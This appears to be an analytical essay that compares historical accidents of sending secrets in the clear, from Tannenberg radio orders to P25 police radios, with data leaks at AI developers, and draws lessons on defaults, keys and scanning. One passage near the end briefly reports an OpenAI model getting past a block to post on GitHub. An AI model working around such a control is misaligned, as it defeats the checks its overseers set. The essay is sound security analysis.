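The Russians had ciphers but had not given every unit the means to use them. ASA Review concludes that the corps receiving Samsonov's order had no cipher key, so it could not have read an encrypted version. Jackson (2002), in *Tannenberg*, a paper for the US Army War College, explains that the Russians withheld complete codes from some corps for fear that the Germans would capture them. Few of the men knew how to use the ciphers anyway. The precaution left the radio network open by default, like the data store behind Anthropic's website, because plain text was the only form that every corps could read.

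Samsonov's staff presumably knew that the order was unencrypted, so it was an accident only in the sense that they didn't expect the enemy to read it. Accounts differ on how careless this was. Wilhelm Flicke, a German intercept officer, writes in *The Early Development of Communications Intelligence* that many in the Russian army had not grasped that the enemy could hear their radio as well as they could. Military History Matters' *The Battle of Tannenberg* (2014) rejects the charge of incompetence, saying both sides knew that much plain-text radio was fairly safe because catching it took many trained operators. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art and science of intelligence in war* describes the decision as a gamble that the enemy would respond too late.

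The Germans took the same gamble in France, which makes the second view more convincing. Flicke reports that French listeners picked up some 350 messages from one German cavalry corps in 14 days. Many were encrypted, but the operators also referred to their contents in plain text, which helped the French solve them.

Historians also disagree about how far the intercepted orders decided the battle. ASA Review and Flicke both call them decisive, but the two accounts share whole sentences and probably a source, so their agreement adds little evidence. The official German history says the commanders made their critical decisions without the two orders. ASA Review replies that no general would admit to owing a victory to intelligence. Yet ASA Review itself says Hindenburg's plan was essentially complete on the evening of 23 August, before either order reached him.

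There is better evidence that interception mattered once the fighting had begun. At 8 a.m. on 28 August, Russian messages disclosed where one corps was marching, and German headquarters immediately sent an aeroplane with orders for one of its own corps to hurry to the same area. The Germans also had advantages unrelated to radio. Kibak (2020), in *The Battle of Tannenberg*, notes that a German staff officer expected Rennenkampf to be slow to help Samsonov because the two belonged to rival factions. Jackson points out that German generals had rehearsed the defence of East Prussia in exercises since 1891, and warns against treating interception as the whole explanation. The two orders probably made an existing plan much safer to carry out, but no one can say whether it would have failed without them.

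### Removed safeguards: one-time pads used twice

Soviet spies and diplomats used a far stronger system in the Second World War. A clerk turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad. The receiver subtracted the same digits using an identical page. If the digits are truly random and nobody uses them again, an eavesdropper can learn nothing from the encrypted message except its length, even with unlimited computing power.

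In early 1942, with the German army deep inside the Soviet Union and demand for one-time pads high, the Soviet makers printed tens of thousands of pages twice and bound the copies into different pads. Like the Microsoft team that released a model without its toxicity test, they skipped a step that the rest of the system relied on. The clerks who used the pads could not tell that pages had been duplicated.

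A small example shows why using a key twice is so damaging. Suppose two clerks encrypt the words NORTH and TANKS with the same key, numbering the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Text | N O R T H | T A N K S |
| Text as numbers | 13, 14, 17, 19, 7 | 19, 0, 13, 10, 18 |
| Secret key | 5, 20, 9, 14, 2 | 5, 20, 9, 14, 2 |
| Sum, minus 26 if it is over 25 | 18, 8, 0, 7, 9 | 24, 20, 22, 24, 20 |

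An eavesdropper sees only the last row. She subtracts the first message from the second, adding 26 whenever the answer is negative, and gets 6, 12, 22, 17, 11. These are also the differences between the two original words, because the same key was used for both messages and subtracting cancels it out.

She can now test guesses. If she guesses that the first word is SOUTH and adds the differences, the second word comes out as YAQKS, so the guess is wrong. NORTH gives TANKS. A correct guess about one message produces readable text in the other, and she can then subtract either text from its encrypted version to recover the key. If the key had been used only once, every five-letter word would have fit equally well.

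US Army codebreakers found the duplicated pages in 1943. After removing the pad's encryption, they still had to reconstruct the codebook, and they did not begin to read spies' messages until 1946. The project, later codenamed Venona, continued until 1980 and recovered all or part of about 3,000 messages, most of them from the 1940s. The great majority of Soviet messages stayed unreadable because the clerks had encrypted them with pages they used only once. The Soviet Union could issue new pads, but these would not protect messages the Americans had already recorded.

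### Removed safeguards: a silenced warning in Debian

The Soviet printers must have known they were printing duplicate pages. The programmer who weakened the Debian operating system's keys was trying to get rid of a warning.

Debian uses OpenSSL, an encryption library, to generate keys. OpenSSL gathers unpredictable data from the computer, mixes it and derives keys from the result. A debugging tool reported that OpenSSL was reading memory before anything had been written to it, which led the Debian programmer to two nearly identical lines of code. One could be removed safely, but the other mixed in the unpredictable data.

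On a mailing list for OpenSSL developers, he asked about the lines and said he was unsure how removing them would affect the random numbers. One developer replied that he favoured removing them if it helped with debugging. In May 2006 the programmer disabled both lines, and the warning disappeared.

After the change, only the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program, varied from one key to the next. It had 32,767 possible values, so Debian could produce only that many different keys for any one key type, key length and kind of processor. An attacker who tried one key every second would get through all of them in about nine hours. By comparison, a properly generated key of just 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

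Anyone who knew about the fault could quickly decrypt messages encrypted with these keys, although the messages were not strictly in the clear. The keys looked random and worked normally, so users had no reason to complain, and almost two years passed before Debian announced the problem in May 2008. HD Moore, who would later plant bait in prompts to AI services, quickly published lists of the possible keys. Installing the corrected software did not repair existing keys, so people had to find and replace every one.

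### Misjudged state: the Tunny operator's second attempt

On 30 August 1941, a German operator sent a message of about 4,000 characters through a cipher machine that the British called Tunny. The machine encrypted text by adding a long stream of key characters to it. Starting the machine's wheels in the same positions always produced the same stream.

The receiving station had not received the message properly and asked for it again. Both operators returned their wheels to the same starting positions, which the rules forbade, and the sender typed the message a second time. He apparently thought he was finishing the first transmission, but he was sending a new message with the same key, much as the ChatGPT server sent a new request over a reused connection that still held an unread answer.

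An exact repeat would have done little harm, since the two encrypted versions would have been identical. But the operator retyped the message by hand and took shortcuts. He began the first version with SPRUCHNUMMER, German for "message number", and the second with SPRUCHNR.

The abbreviation is four letters shorter, so the second version then ran four letters ahead of the first. This made the messages much easier for John Tiltman, a British codebreaker, to break. Whenever he worked out part of the second version, he also knew the next four letters of the first. Those gave him the next four letters of the second, and so on until another abbreviation changed the gap. He eventually recovered both versions and, from them, about 4,000 characters of key. Bill Tutte, another codebreaker at Bletchley Park, used this key to work out how the machine was built. By early 1942 the British understood its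 structure without having seen one.

### Misjudged state: federal agents on open radios

The best evidence of how often ordinary users mistakenly send secrets in the clear comes from a study of police radios, not from a few famous cases. *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt* (Clark, Goodspeed et al., 2011) measured how much sensitive speech US federal agents sent unencrypted, mostly while believing that their radios were encrypting it.

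The agents used P25, a set of standards for digital two-way radio common among police forces and other public agencies. Encryption is optional in P25, and users of radios that support it usually turn it on or off with a switch.

The researchers listened to real operations because they doubted that laboratory volunteers would care about secrecy as much as agents at work. They set up receivers in two metropolitan areas, using a model sold to radio hobbyists for about $1,000. The US government does not publish which agencies use which of its roughly 2,000 voice channels, so the team spent several months listening for the sensitive ones. They identified 114 frequencies in one area and 109 in the other.

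They then recorded unencrypted speech on these frequencies for a total of two years, adding receivers over time. Some receivers stayed on the busiest frequencies while others scanned the rest. US law allows anyone to listen to unencrypted police radio, and the team kept no details that could identify agents or suspects. Each day they sampled the speech, set aside radio tests and other harmless talk, and sorted the remainder by the apparent reason it was in the clear.

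Between March and May 2011, researchers intercepted a mean of 23 minutes of unintended sensitive speech per city per day. They heard less than a minute on some days, particularly at weekends, and several hours on others. The agents named informants and targets, described undercover officers and their cars, and discussed forthcoming raids. Some agents were protecting senior officials or investigating terrorism. The speech came from every law enforcement agency in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security.

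Spread evenly over the frequencies, 23 minutes is about 12 seconds per frequency per day. An agent might seldom notice such a small lapse, but an eavesdropper scanning every frequency would hear something useful on most days.

No one can convert the 23 minutes into an error rate, because the researchers could not listen to encrypted speech and did not publish its total length. They say only that the agents encrypted most of their traffic successfully. They also found some clear speech on every sensitive frequency, but this was almost inevitable, because they identified sensitive frequencies by the clear speech on them and would have missed any whose users always encrypted.

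The team's other publications give slightly different numbers. *P25 Security Mitigation Guide* (Blaze, Clark and colleagues, 2011) mentions thousands of unintended clear transmissions each day. At 23 minutes per city, each transmission would have lasted little more than a second, so the measured minutes are probably more reliable than the count.

### Why a radio in the wrong mode seemed to work

The switch on a P25 radio controls only what the radio sends. A radio plays any clear speech it receives on its channel, whatever the position of its own switch. It also plays encrypted speech, provided it holds the right key. Two agents with the same key can therefore always hear each other:

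| Speaker's switch | Listener's switch | Can the colleague hear? | Can a stranger hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Encrypted | Yes | No |
| Encrypted | Clear | Yes | No |
| Clear | Encrypted | Yes | Yes |
| Clear | Clear | Yes | Yes |

Suppose four agents are following a suspect, and one accidentally switches her radio to clear (unencrypted) mode while changing channel. Her colleagues' radios still play her voice, and hers still decrypts their replies, so the conversation sounds normal to all four, but a stranger with a scanner can hear her half. Similarly, ChatGPT users who misread the "discoverable" box couldn't tell from the link they shared, because it worked whether or not the box was ticked.

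The radios indicated whether speech was encrypted, but the signs were easy to miss. On the Motorola model that the researchers examined, the encryption switch shared a stem with the channel knob, and its only label was a small circle with a line through it, a symbol many cars use for air vents. A light flashed quickly when incoming speech was encrypted and slowly when it was clear, but the slow flash could also mean a busy channel or a low battery. An agent holding the radio to her ear could not see the light. Technicians could turn on a warning beep, but the radio made the same sound when someone pressed a button.

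The manual was little help. It was nearly 150 pages long because each customer could assign the buttons differently, and it often referred readers to their radio technician to find out what a switch did.

*One-Way Cryptography* (Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues, 2011) reports no case, in two years of recordings, in which colleagues noticed that a lone agent was speaking in the clear and told her.

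### Three ways to end up in the clear

Clark and colleagues traced all the sensitive speech they sampled to three situations, each responsible for roughly a third of it.

In **individual errors**, one or more agents transmitted in the clear while the rest of the group encrypted. These agents must have had the right key, since they could follow their colleagues' encrypted replies.

In **group errors**, everyone was transmitting in the clear but believed they were encrypted. Some agents said that they had just loaded new keys and were now encrypting, when they weren't. Others explained to a colleague how to turn encryption on but gave the steps for turning it off.

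In **keying failures**, at least one agent lacked the current key and could not hear the others, so the whole group agreed to switch to clear. Some agencies changed their keys monthly or even weekly and sent out the new ones by radio, but delivery often failed. Agents in the field could not make up a temporary key among themselves, so they had to either leave someone out or turn off encryption for everyone.

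Many disclosures of this last kind were probably unintended, even though the agents chose to speak in the clear and said so on the air. Once they had switched, they made little effort to disguise what they were discussing and often seemed to forget that strangers could hear.

Blaze and colleagues attribute about half the clear transmissions to poor feedback from the radio and half to missing keys. This doesn't quite match the division into three equal parts, in which missing keys would account for only a third. The proportions are evidently rough, but on either count missing keys caused a large share of the clear transmissions, and paying more attention to the switch would not have prevented those.

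Attackers can also exploit the habit of giving up on encryption. Clark and colleagues reprogrammed a toy text messenger and showed that it could block P25 speech by transmitting less than 4 per cent of the time. An attacker could block only encrypted transmissions, and agents who were used to encryption failing would probably blame the equipment and switch encryption off.

### What the researchers recommended

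The first remedy was to disable the switch and tie encryption to the channel. An agency that uses a frequency called Tac1 for both encrypted and unencrypted speech would set up two channels on it, with names such as "Tac1 Secure" and "Tac1 Clear". The agent would see the mode in the channel's name and could not change it by bumping the switch.

Blaze and colleagues add a step that makes mistakes obvious. Every P25 transmission carries an access code, and a radio can stay silent when the code is wrong. If the clear and secure channels have different codes, an agent on the clear channel by mistake can't hear colleagues on the secure one, and they can't hear her. No one answers, so she notices the mistake within a minute or so, and only her first words go out in the clear.

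The drawback is that an agent without a key who needs urgent help might call on the clear channel and reach no one. The researchers accept that this makes some emergencies harder to handle, but think agents will find the radios easier to understand. The codes also don't protect against an impostor, who can copy them.

The other main remedy was to change keys much less often. Frequent changes come from military practice, where an enemy may capture a radio with its keys inside. The researchers argue that this seldom happens to police, and that a modern cipher can safely protect years of traffic with one key. They propose loading a few long-lasting keys into every radio and replacing them only after someone loses a radio. If a thief took a radio and nobody noticed, he could listen for a long time, but the researchers consider this safer than a system that regularly leaves whole teams transmitting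 in the clear.

Older experience also suggests that changing keys can itself cause leaks. Flicke writes that in 1915 Russian stations often sent the same message in both the old key and the new one, which helped the Austrians break each new key within days.

### Whose fault was it?

In *Why (special agent) Johnny (still) Can't Encrypt*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze writes that the problem "rests squarely with the radios, not their users", and he disagrees that the agents needed more training. He argues that users might be at fault for rare, isolated lapses, but not for a steady volume of them across many agencies.

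In April 2013, Nextgov's *Encrypted Federal Radios Can Be as Revealing as Police Scanners* quoted Blaze as saying that only the Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail, was encrypting reliably. The article does not explain how the service managed this. Its record would suggest that training or discipline can achieve more than Blaze allows if the inspectors had ordinary P25 radios with the usual settings, but would support his view if their technicians had set up the radios differently.

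By then the researchers had been working with federal agencies for about two years. Blaze told Nextgov that controls had tightened "only to a very limited extent" and that the fundamental problems remained. Motorola later released an update that lets some of its radios ignore clear speech while in encrypted mode, though customers have to turn this on for each channel.

### Radios that broadcast and telephones that negotiate

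Clark and colleagues compare P25 with the STU-III and its successor the STE, telephones that the US government used for classified conversations and that seemed to have far fewer such faults. They attribute much of the difference to the telephones' ability to exchange signals with each other before anyone says anything confidential.

Secure telephones agree on how to encrypt a call before the conversation starts. If either phone lacks a valid key, the attempt fails and both callers find out before saying anything secret. A P25 radio, by contrast, exchanges nothing with its listeners before it transmits. The sender's radio alone determines the encryption, as soon as the agent presses the button. Blaze (2011) said in *One-Way Cryptography (Transcript of Discussion)* that everything needed to secure such a message must therefore happen in advance.

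Clark and colleagues think that this reverses which choice is safe. Two telephones can start from the strongest encryption they share, but someone broadcasting to a group has to guess what the listeners can decrypt. If getting the message through matters most, the safest guess is that they can decrypt nothing. Samsonov's headquarters faced this problem in 1914, when it had an urgent order for a corps that had no key.

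The researchers see the same weakness in email, which people also send without first checking what the recipient can decrypt. They admit that almost no one, themselves included, routinely encrypts their email.

Negotiation does not remove every chance of error. A STU-III call began as an ordinary telephone call and stayed that way until the callers chose to make it secure, so they could say too much before then. Once they had switched, though, each telephone showed that the other was encrypting too, which the agents' radios did not show clearly.

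### Listening to one's own side

The federal agencies could have found their mistakes as the researchers did, by buying some receivers and listening. Armies have long monitored their own radio traffic. *German Traffic Analysis*, a volume on German wartime intelligence, reports that the Soviet forces seem to have checked theirs for serious lapses during the Second World War, but that lower-level units remained very careless. In January 1943, the Germans learned from Russian radio operators' chat that a British and American delegation was visiting the front.

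The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American military communications as well as intercepting foreign ones. According to its declassified histories, teams from the armed services extensively monitored American radios and telephones in Vietnam and reported what an enemy could learn. They heard soldiers discuss positions and coming operations in plain speech, or in homemade codes that a listener could soon break.

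Unlike the federal agents, most of these soldiers knew they were speaking in the clear. The army had speech encryption equipment, but it was scarce at first, heavy and prone to overheating. Many commanders also doubted that the enemy could follow English conversations quickly enough to use them, an assumption much like the one the Russians had made in 1914.

Monitoring also revealed leaks that no single speaker could have noticed. In 1966, an investigation codenamed Purple Dragon began examining how North Vietnam was getting advance warning of American bombing raids. It found that routine unencrypted messages, including notices to air traffic controllers, gave many of the raids away.

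The monitors could show commanders what an enemy might hear, but for years they had little proof that anyone was listening. In December 1969, American troops captured an enemy listening unit near Saigon with its radios and notebooks. The listeners had filled the notebooks with American conversations, written down in English.

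## Where does the comparison with secure communications fail?

Past cases of secrets sent unencrypted explain a good deal about how AI developers lose data, but the comparison can also mislead. A name spoken over a police radio, a source file and a model's weights differ in how easily their owner could have prevented the disclosure and in what the owner can do afterward.

### What carries over

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) likened forgetting to click an email program's encrypt button to accidentally setting private files so that anyone can read them. They tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program that was well designed by the standards of ordinary software, and found that most participants could not sign and encrypt a message within 90 minutes.

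Whitten and Tygar blamed features of security in general. People sit down to send an email rather than manage their security, so they easily assume it is working. The state of a security system is also complicated, and a short summary on a screen rarely captures it.

Protection is optional in both P25 radios and cloud storage, because some radio calls must reach people without keys and some files are meant for the public. Users are busy with other things and can't easily see whether protection is on. If they get the setting wrong, their work carries on as usual.

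A technically excellent safeguard can fail because people need to get their work done. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a volume of lectures he gave to new NSA staff in 1966, Boak (1973) recalls designing very secure systems that customers rejected for simpler, faster or cheaper ones. He warned that if security features were too difficult, customers would "keep on communicating in the clear". Maneki, in *Remembering the Lessons of the Vietnam War*, quotes an officer who saw this first-hand. The army had given helicopter pilots a pad and pencil to strap to one knee, so that they could look up codes proving who they were. Flying took both hands and both feet, and a pilot who looked down at his leg couldn't watch his gauges.

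These conditions also make one another worse. Clark and colleagues point out that agents who often have to turn encryption off because someone lacks the current key are more likely to leave it off when everyone has the key. Similarly, company staff who routinely open a storage container for a quick transfer risk leaving it open when they don't need to.

### An owner can replace a key but not a model

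An army that loses a cipher key can issue a new one, and if it notices the loss in time, its later messages are safe. Boak explains that the key completely determines how a system encrypts. The army can therefore replace only the key and keep using the same machines.

The owner of a leaked encryption key can switch to a new one, but a developer has no similar way to disable a copy of a model's weights. If a stranger copies them, the copy will still run even if the developer changes every password in the company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that developers who deliberately publish weights can no longer monitor every user, ban those who misuse the model, improve the safeguards in every copy or withdraw the model. The same would apply to weights that got out by accident.

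However, no one can recall a message either. Whitten and Tygar call this the "barn door" property: once a secret has been unprotected, even briefly, its owner can't be sure that no one has read it. On this view, the comparison seems to fail only because it compares something replaceable with something irreplaceable. AI developers have replaceable secrets too, such as the leaked xAI keys.

This is a good reply, so weights should be classed with messages rather than keys. But losing weights is still worse than losing most messages. Hindenburg could learn from Samsonov's order only where certain troops would be on certain days, whereas someone with a copy of a model can ask it new questions for years.

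### How quickly a leaked model loses its value

Most messages matter less as time passes, and Boak thought their protection should reflect this. An artillery spotter's message naming a target has no value once the shell has landed, so the NSA might protect it with a slip of paper good for a few minutes or hours. For some top secret messages, the agency wanted systems that would resist attack for centuries.

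A model's advantage also fades, because other developers catch up and some of them publish their weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and identified the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025 by the same method.

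The estimate uses a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Because its scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Even four months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside hosts, and a host that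 runs an open model badly will make the gap look larger. Epoch AI's other reservation, that closed developers don't always release their best models, matters more here because an unreleased model's weights could be the most valuable ones to lose.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and its weights leak on 1 March. If open models lag closed ones by four months, anyone could download an equally capable model by 1 May, so the developer would lose two months of exclusive use. With an eight-month lag, it would lose six. The commercial lead over other closed developers may be shorter still. Epoch AI's scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and April 2026, differ by only half a point. The average gap between open and closed models at the time was eight points.

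A leaked model keeps all its capabilities, including any dangerous ones, though it becomes less rare as open models catch up. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October 2026, puts a newer version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on such skills. If a leading closed model's weights leaked on the day of its release, defenders would lose all of this preparation time.

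Open models also may not keep up with closed ones. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar gains.

The lag also doesn't matter for any private text the model has memorised, because a patient's diagnosis doesn't go out of date when a better model appears. If a copy can't be recovered, the developer loses some months of advantage and the public loses time to prepare, which matters only if the model is dangerous, but the patient could be harmed for life.

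### Where the protected part ends

Encryption clearly separates the original text, which a stranger can read, from the encrypted version, which a stranger can't. A developer can't separate a working model this way, because customers must be able to read its answers, and an answer may include a memorised phone number. The weights don't store the number separately, so the developer can't encrypt that part and publish the rest.

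Most other material in a pipeline is easier to separate. A package either contains a source map or doesn't, and strangers either can or can't open a file of chats. For these, the distinction is at least as clear as it was in radio communications.

In practice, encrypting the speech on a P25 radio didn't hide everything the radio sent. Every P25 radio sends an identifying number with its speech. The standard lets radios encrypt that number, but Clark and colleagues never captured a transmission that did so, even when the speech was encrypted. An eavesdropper could therefore record which radios were active and when, without decrypting the speech. Other labels have to stay readable because the relay stations don't hold the keys.

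Deciding which data to share and which to keep private is a harder problem. Whitten and Tygar observe that software can automatically secure a whole channel, but it can't set the right access rules for someone who wants to share some files but not others, because only that person knows which ones.

The main radio remedy applies only partly to AI pipelines. An agency can set a channel to encrypt everything without causing harm, as long as everyone on the channel has the key. Making everything private would likewise suit a database of user conversations, which strangers should never see, but not the store behind Anthropic's website, which held public banners as well as private drafts.

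### A signal passes, but a file waits

A spoken sentence reaches only the people who are listening or recording at that moment. Boak told his students that even the Soviet Union couldn't intercept all American communications at once and had to choose its targets. A file on an open server remains available to anyone who finds it later, and to automatic crawlers, which don't choose targets.

Small risks add up over days as they do over releases. If a stranger had, say, a 1 per cent chance of finding an open file each day, the chance that the file had been found would be about 26 per cent after 30 days and over 99.99 per cent after 1,069 days, which is how long Microsoft's signed link was public.

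Eavesdroppers have to capture a message when it is sent, whereas a stranger who first takes an interest in a company a year after its mistake can still download a file that was left open. Recording narrows this difference, since it let the Americans read Soviet messages years later, but they could read only the messages that someone had recorded at the time.

If the owner of a publicly accessible file finds the mistake before anyone else does, restricting access prevents the disclosure, but a police agent who notices that her radio's encryption is off can protect only what she hasn't said yet. Searching for one's own mistakes is therefore more useful to an AI developer than to a police force.

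The size of the data is a smaller difference between the two fields than it first appears. P25 radios send 9,600 bits a second, so the 23 minutes of sensitive speech that Clark and colleagues heard per city per day would come to about 1.7 megabytes. That is a small fraction of the size of the Claude Code source map, yet the speech included informants' names. A terabyte of weights would take 26 years to send at that speed, but keys and patients' names are as short as anything an agent says on the radio, so size doesn't protect most of what a pipeline can disclose. Size does little to protect even weights if they are in an open cloud container, which a stranger can copy in hours.

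### What someone can check beforehand

A software package is complete before any outsider receives it, so a program can examine every file inside and refuse to publish the package if something is wrong. No one can check an agent's sentence in advance, because it doesn't exist until she says it.

The NSA had no such opportunity with radio. The monitoring teams in Vietnam could report a lapse only after an enemy might have heard it, and Maneki notes that they couldn't listen to everything. In the 1960s the agency began promoting surveys to prevent leaks. Investigators picked an item of information and followed it from origin to final destination, interviewing everyone who handled it.

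The Purple Dragon investigators found that orders containing clues to the take-off times of bombing raids were going to 120 organisations, and the American command in Vietnam then shortened the list. A company could trace a customer's sentence through its transcripts, suppliers and logs in the same way. But this kind of survey only identifies likely leaks in advance, while a release check can stop the package that contains the mistake.

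The radio study is a poor guide to how often to expect software releases to leak sensitive data. The agents made many short transmissions a day, and nothing stopped a transmission when the switch was set wrong. A developer might publish one release a day and can check each one before it goes out. Using the radio study to argue that a steady rate of accidents is unavoidable would excuse mistakes that a simple program could have caught.

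The contrast has limits. No one can inspect speech in advance, but technicians can set the radio's mode beforehand, so the agents' leaks were also more preventable than they look. Fred Lothrop, one of Maneki's officers, says that newer military devices encrypt automatically, without relying on the user. Meanwhile, some AI disclosures don't pass through a package. A developer can't search model weights for a private fact as it can search a folder for a source map. An AI agent that posts to a forum generates its text only moments before posting, much like someone speaking, although software can hold the post until a person has read it.

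### Operators, programs and agents

Military operators have rules and training, while much of a pipeline runs with no one watching. This difference would make the radio history a weak guide if operators had reliably followed their rules, but their training in Vietnam was limited. Maneki reports that field commanders often arrived with no instruction in communications security. Signallers served for only a year, so many left at about the time they had learned good habits. The specialists who found their mistakes could only advise commanders, who were free to ignore them.

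Some commanders had good reasons to keep the same radio call signs. Changing them regularly would have made units harder for the enemy to identify, but keeping them the same saved many lives because everyone knew exactly how to call for a rescue helicopter. Few steps in an AI pipeline involve a choice between security and saving lives, so developers have less excuse for making exceptions to security rules.

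Unattended programs make different mistakes from human operators. A build tool doesn't skip steps out of fatigue or impatience, but it also doesn't flag a file that merely looks out of place, so it will repeat a wrong setting in every release. Having people involved is less of an advantage here than it might seem, since the agents' colleagues could have noticed a lone unencrypted transmission and apparently didn't.

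AI agents are more like the soldiers who invented their own codes when the official ones took too long. The AI agents choose how to reach a goal, and they may choose a way that nobody planned for. But the radio cases offer little help with the OpenAI model that got past a block to post on GitHub. The federal agents sent unencrypted speech by using a switch they were allowed to use, without having to defeat a control first. Making the right setting easier to see would do little about a model that works around a control.

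### Assuming an enemy

Boak taught his students to assume that a large and capable opponent was always trying to read American messages, and that it might have 100 times as many analysts. The published volume of his lectures shows how an institution that makes this assumption treats a document. Its first page states that it has covers and pages numbered 1 to 101, and tells each recipient to check that every page is there. It forbids anyone to use the book in an aircraft, classifies any extract as secret, and provides forms for recording who checked the pages and when.

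Software developers routinely share their work. The npm registry publishes whatever a developer doesn't exclude, and public code lets strangers find faults and make improvements. AISI lists several advantages of open weights, including private use on one's own computers and safety research that requires access to the weights. A company that kept every file as secret as Boak's lectures on communications security once were would have trouble releasing anything.

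The armed forces did not consistently secure their communications either. Maneki describes a long tradition of communicating in plain language. Security staff found it hard to end because secure methods took extra time, trouble and money. Boak also accepted that the NSA couldn't protect everything. The army's teletype link to Arlington Cemetery, which carried funeral arrangements, was a very low priority. He aimed to make each kind of message take more resources to exploit than it was worth.

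That aim suits encrypted messages but doesn't protect anything unencrypted. A $1,000 receiver was enough to hear the agents' speech, and an internet connection is enough to read an open container. At those prices almost anything is worth copying, so an AI developer can't assume that its data is too uninteresting for anyone to take.

### Which lessons apply to what

The comparison is least useful for weights, and for training data once a model has learned from it. It is most useful for conversations and credentials, which resemble the messages and keys of older systems, but even some advice about keys doesn't transfer. Clark and colleagues advised police to keep the same keys for years. A police key stays inside a radio, whereas programmers paste software keys into scripts, notebooks and settings files.

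| Material | Lesson that transfers | Lesson that does not |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations | Keep protection on at all times instead of leaving a switch | Only people listening at the time can learn the secret |
| Credentials | Replacing a lost key protects whatever comes later | Change keys as rarely as possible |
| Source code and internal documents | Follow each item to everyone who receives it | Some leaks are unavoidable because no one can check beforehand |
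| Training data | Treat even a brief exposure as a possible loss | A clear line separates protected text from readable text, even after training |
| Weights | Match protection to how long the secret keeps its value | The owner can recover by replacing what was lost |

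## What prevents a leak, and what can be done after one?

A company can stop a mistake at several points before an outsider reads any sensitive data. Suppose an engineer at the small company building an assistant for a health insurer copies call transcripts to a cloud container, pastes a database key into a script and publishes the script in a software package. Different safeguards apply to each mistake, and the earliest are settings that someone chose before the engineer started work.

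### Private defaults

If new containers are private by default and the engineer never thinks about access, strangers can't read the transcripts. The same default would have protected Anthropic's unpublished drafts. But if the engineer wants to share one file with someone at the insurer, the private setting blocks that, and she may remove it for the whole container.

A default is stronger if only an administrator can change it. A company should also check its older accounts, because the stricter defaults that Amazon and Microsoft introduced in 2023 did not change existing storage.

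Reports of leaks can't show how many exposures those defaults prevented, because nobody reports a container that stayed private. A better measure would be the share of new containers open to the public before and after the defaults changed, though that share would include many containers that their owners opened on purpose.

### Short-lived credentials with narrow rights

A program can request a new key from a login service whenever it needs one, instead of using the same key for years. The service verifies the program's identity and issues a key that expires after, say, an hour. If the engineer pastes that key into her script on Monday and publishes the script on Wednesday, the key will already have expired.

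A key that expired after an hour would have made the xAI leak nearly harmless. It would probably have expired before the employee read GitGuardian's warning email, whereas the leaked key still worked 59 days after the warning. Automatic expiry also helps owners who never rotate their keys.

A leaked key can do harm even if it expires after an hour. At 1 gigabit per second, a stranger can copy 450 gigabytes in that time, more than enough for a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. A key should therefore have narrow permissions as well as a short life. If a program only needs to add entries to a log, its key should not let it read the log.

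The weak point is how the program proves its identity to the login service. If it uses a permanent password, anyone who finds it can request new keys indefinitely. Cloud providers don't need a stored password to recognise programs running on their own computers, but a script on an engineer's laptop usually needs some other proof of identity. People also extend inconvenient expiry dates, as someone did when Microsoft's signed link stopped working.

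### Scanning before publication

A scanner searches new code for text that looks like a credential. It can block the upload if it runs before the code becomes public, but after that it can only alert the owner to rotate the credential.

Most scanners look for known patterns, such as the fixed letters at the start of many services' keys. This works well for familiar keys, but ordinary passwords have no pattern, and scanners may not yet recognise a new service's keys. According to Wiz, the most common AI-related keys that traditional scanners often miss are those for Perplexity, Weights & Biases, Groq and NVIDIA. Wiz advises AI companies to build detection for keys to their own services first, because many companies leak them.

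The company should scan the finished package as well as the source code, because the build tool can add keys to the package. Many of the keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites were added this way.

Wiz's study provides a little evidence that leaks are avoidable. Wiz found no leaked credentials at one company with 60 public repositories and 28 members on GitHub. It thinks this company probably manages its credentials well, and concludes that leaks are "a preventable issue, not an inevitable artifact of scale". That is plausible, but one company isn't enough to show which practices helped, and Wiz did not report asking the company about them.

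### Why a detector's published score can mislead

Researchers have trained models to find credentials that have no fixed pattern by examining the surrounding code. The models' published scores are high, but *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) found that duplicated test material had inflated them.

Many of these detectors are trained on SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 possible credentials from GitHub. Programmers copy a lot of code, so 69 per cent of the samples had the same text around the possible credential as another sample, and another 9 per cent were near-duplicates. If a researcher splits the collection at random into training and test sets, copies of the same code end up in both ("data leakage" in the machine-learning sense), and a detector can score well on the test by memorising them.

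Soltaniani and Ghafari took 23,352 samples in seven programming languages, of which 3,134 were real credentials. They scored four detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of real credentials the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of harmless samples it flags, and TN is the number it ignores.

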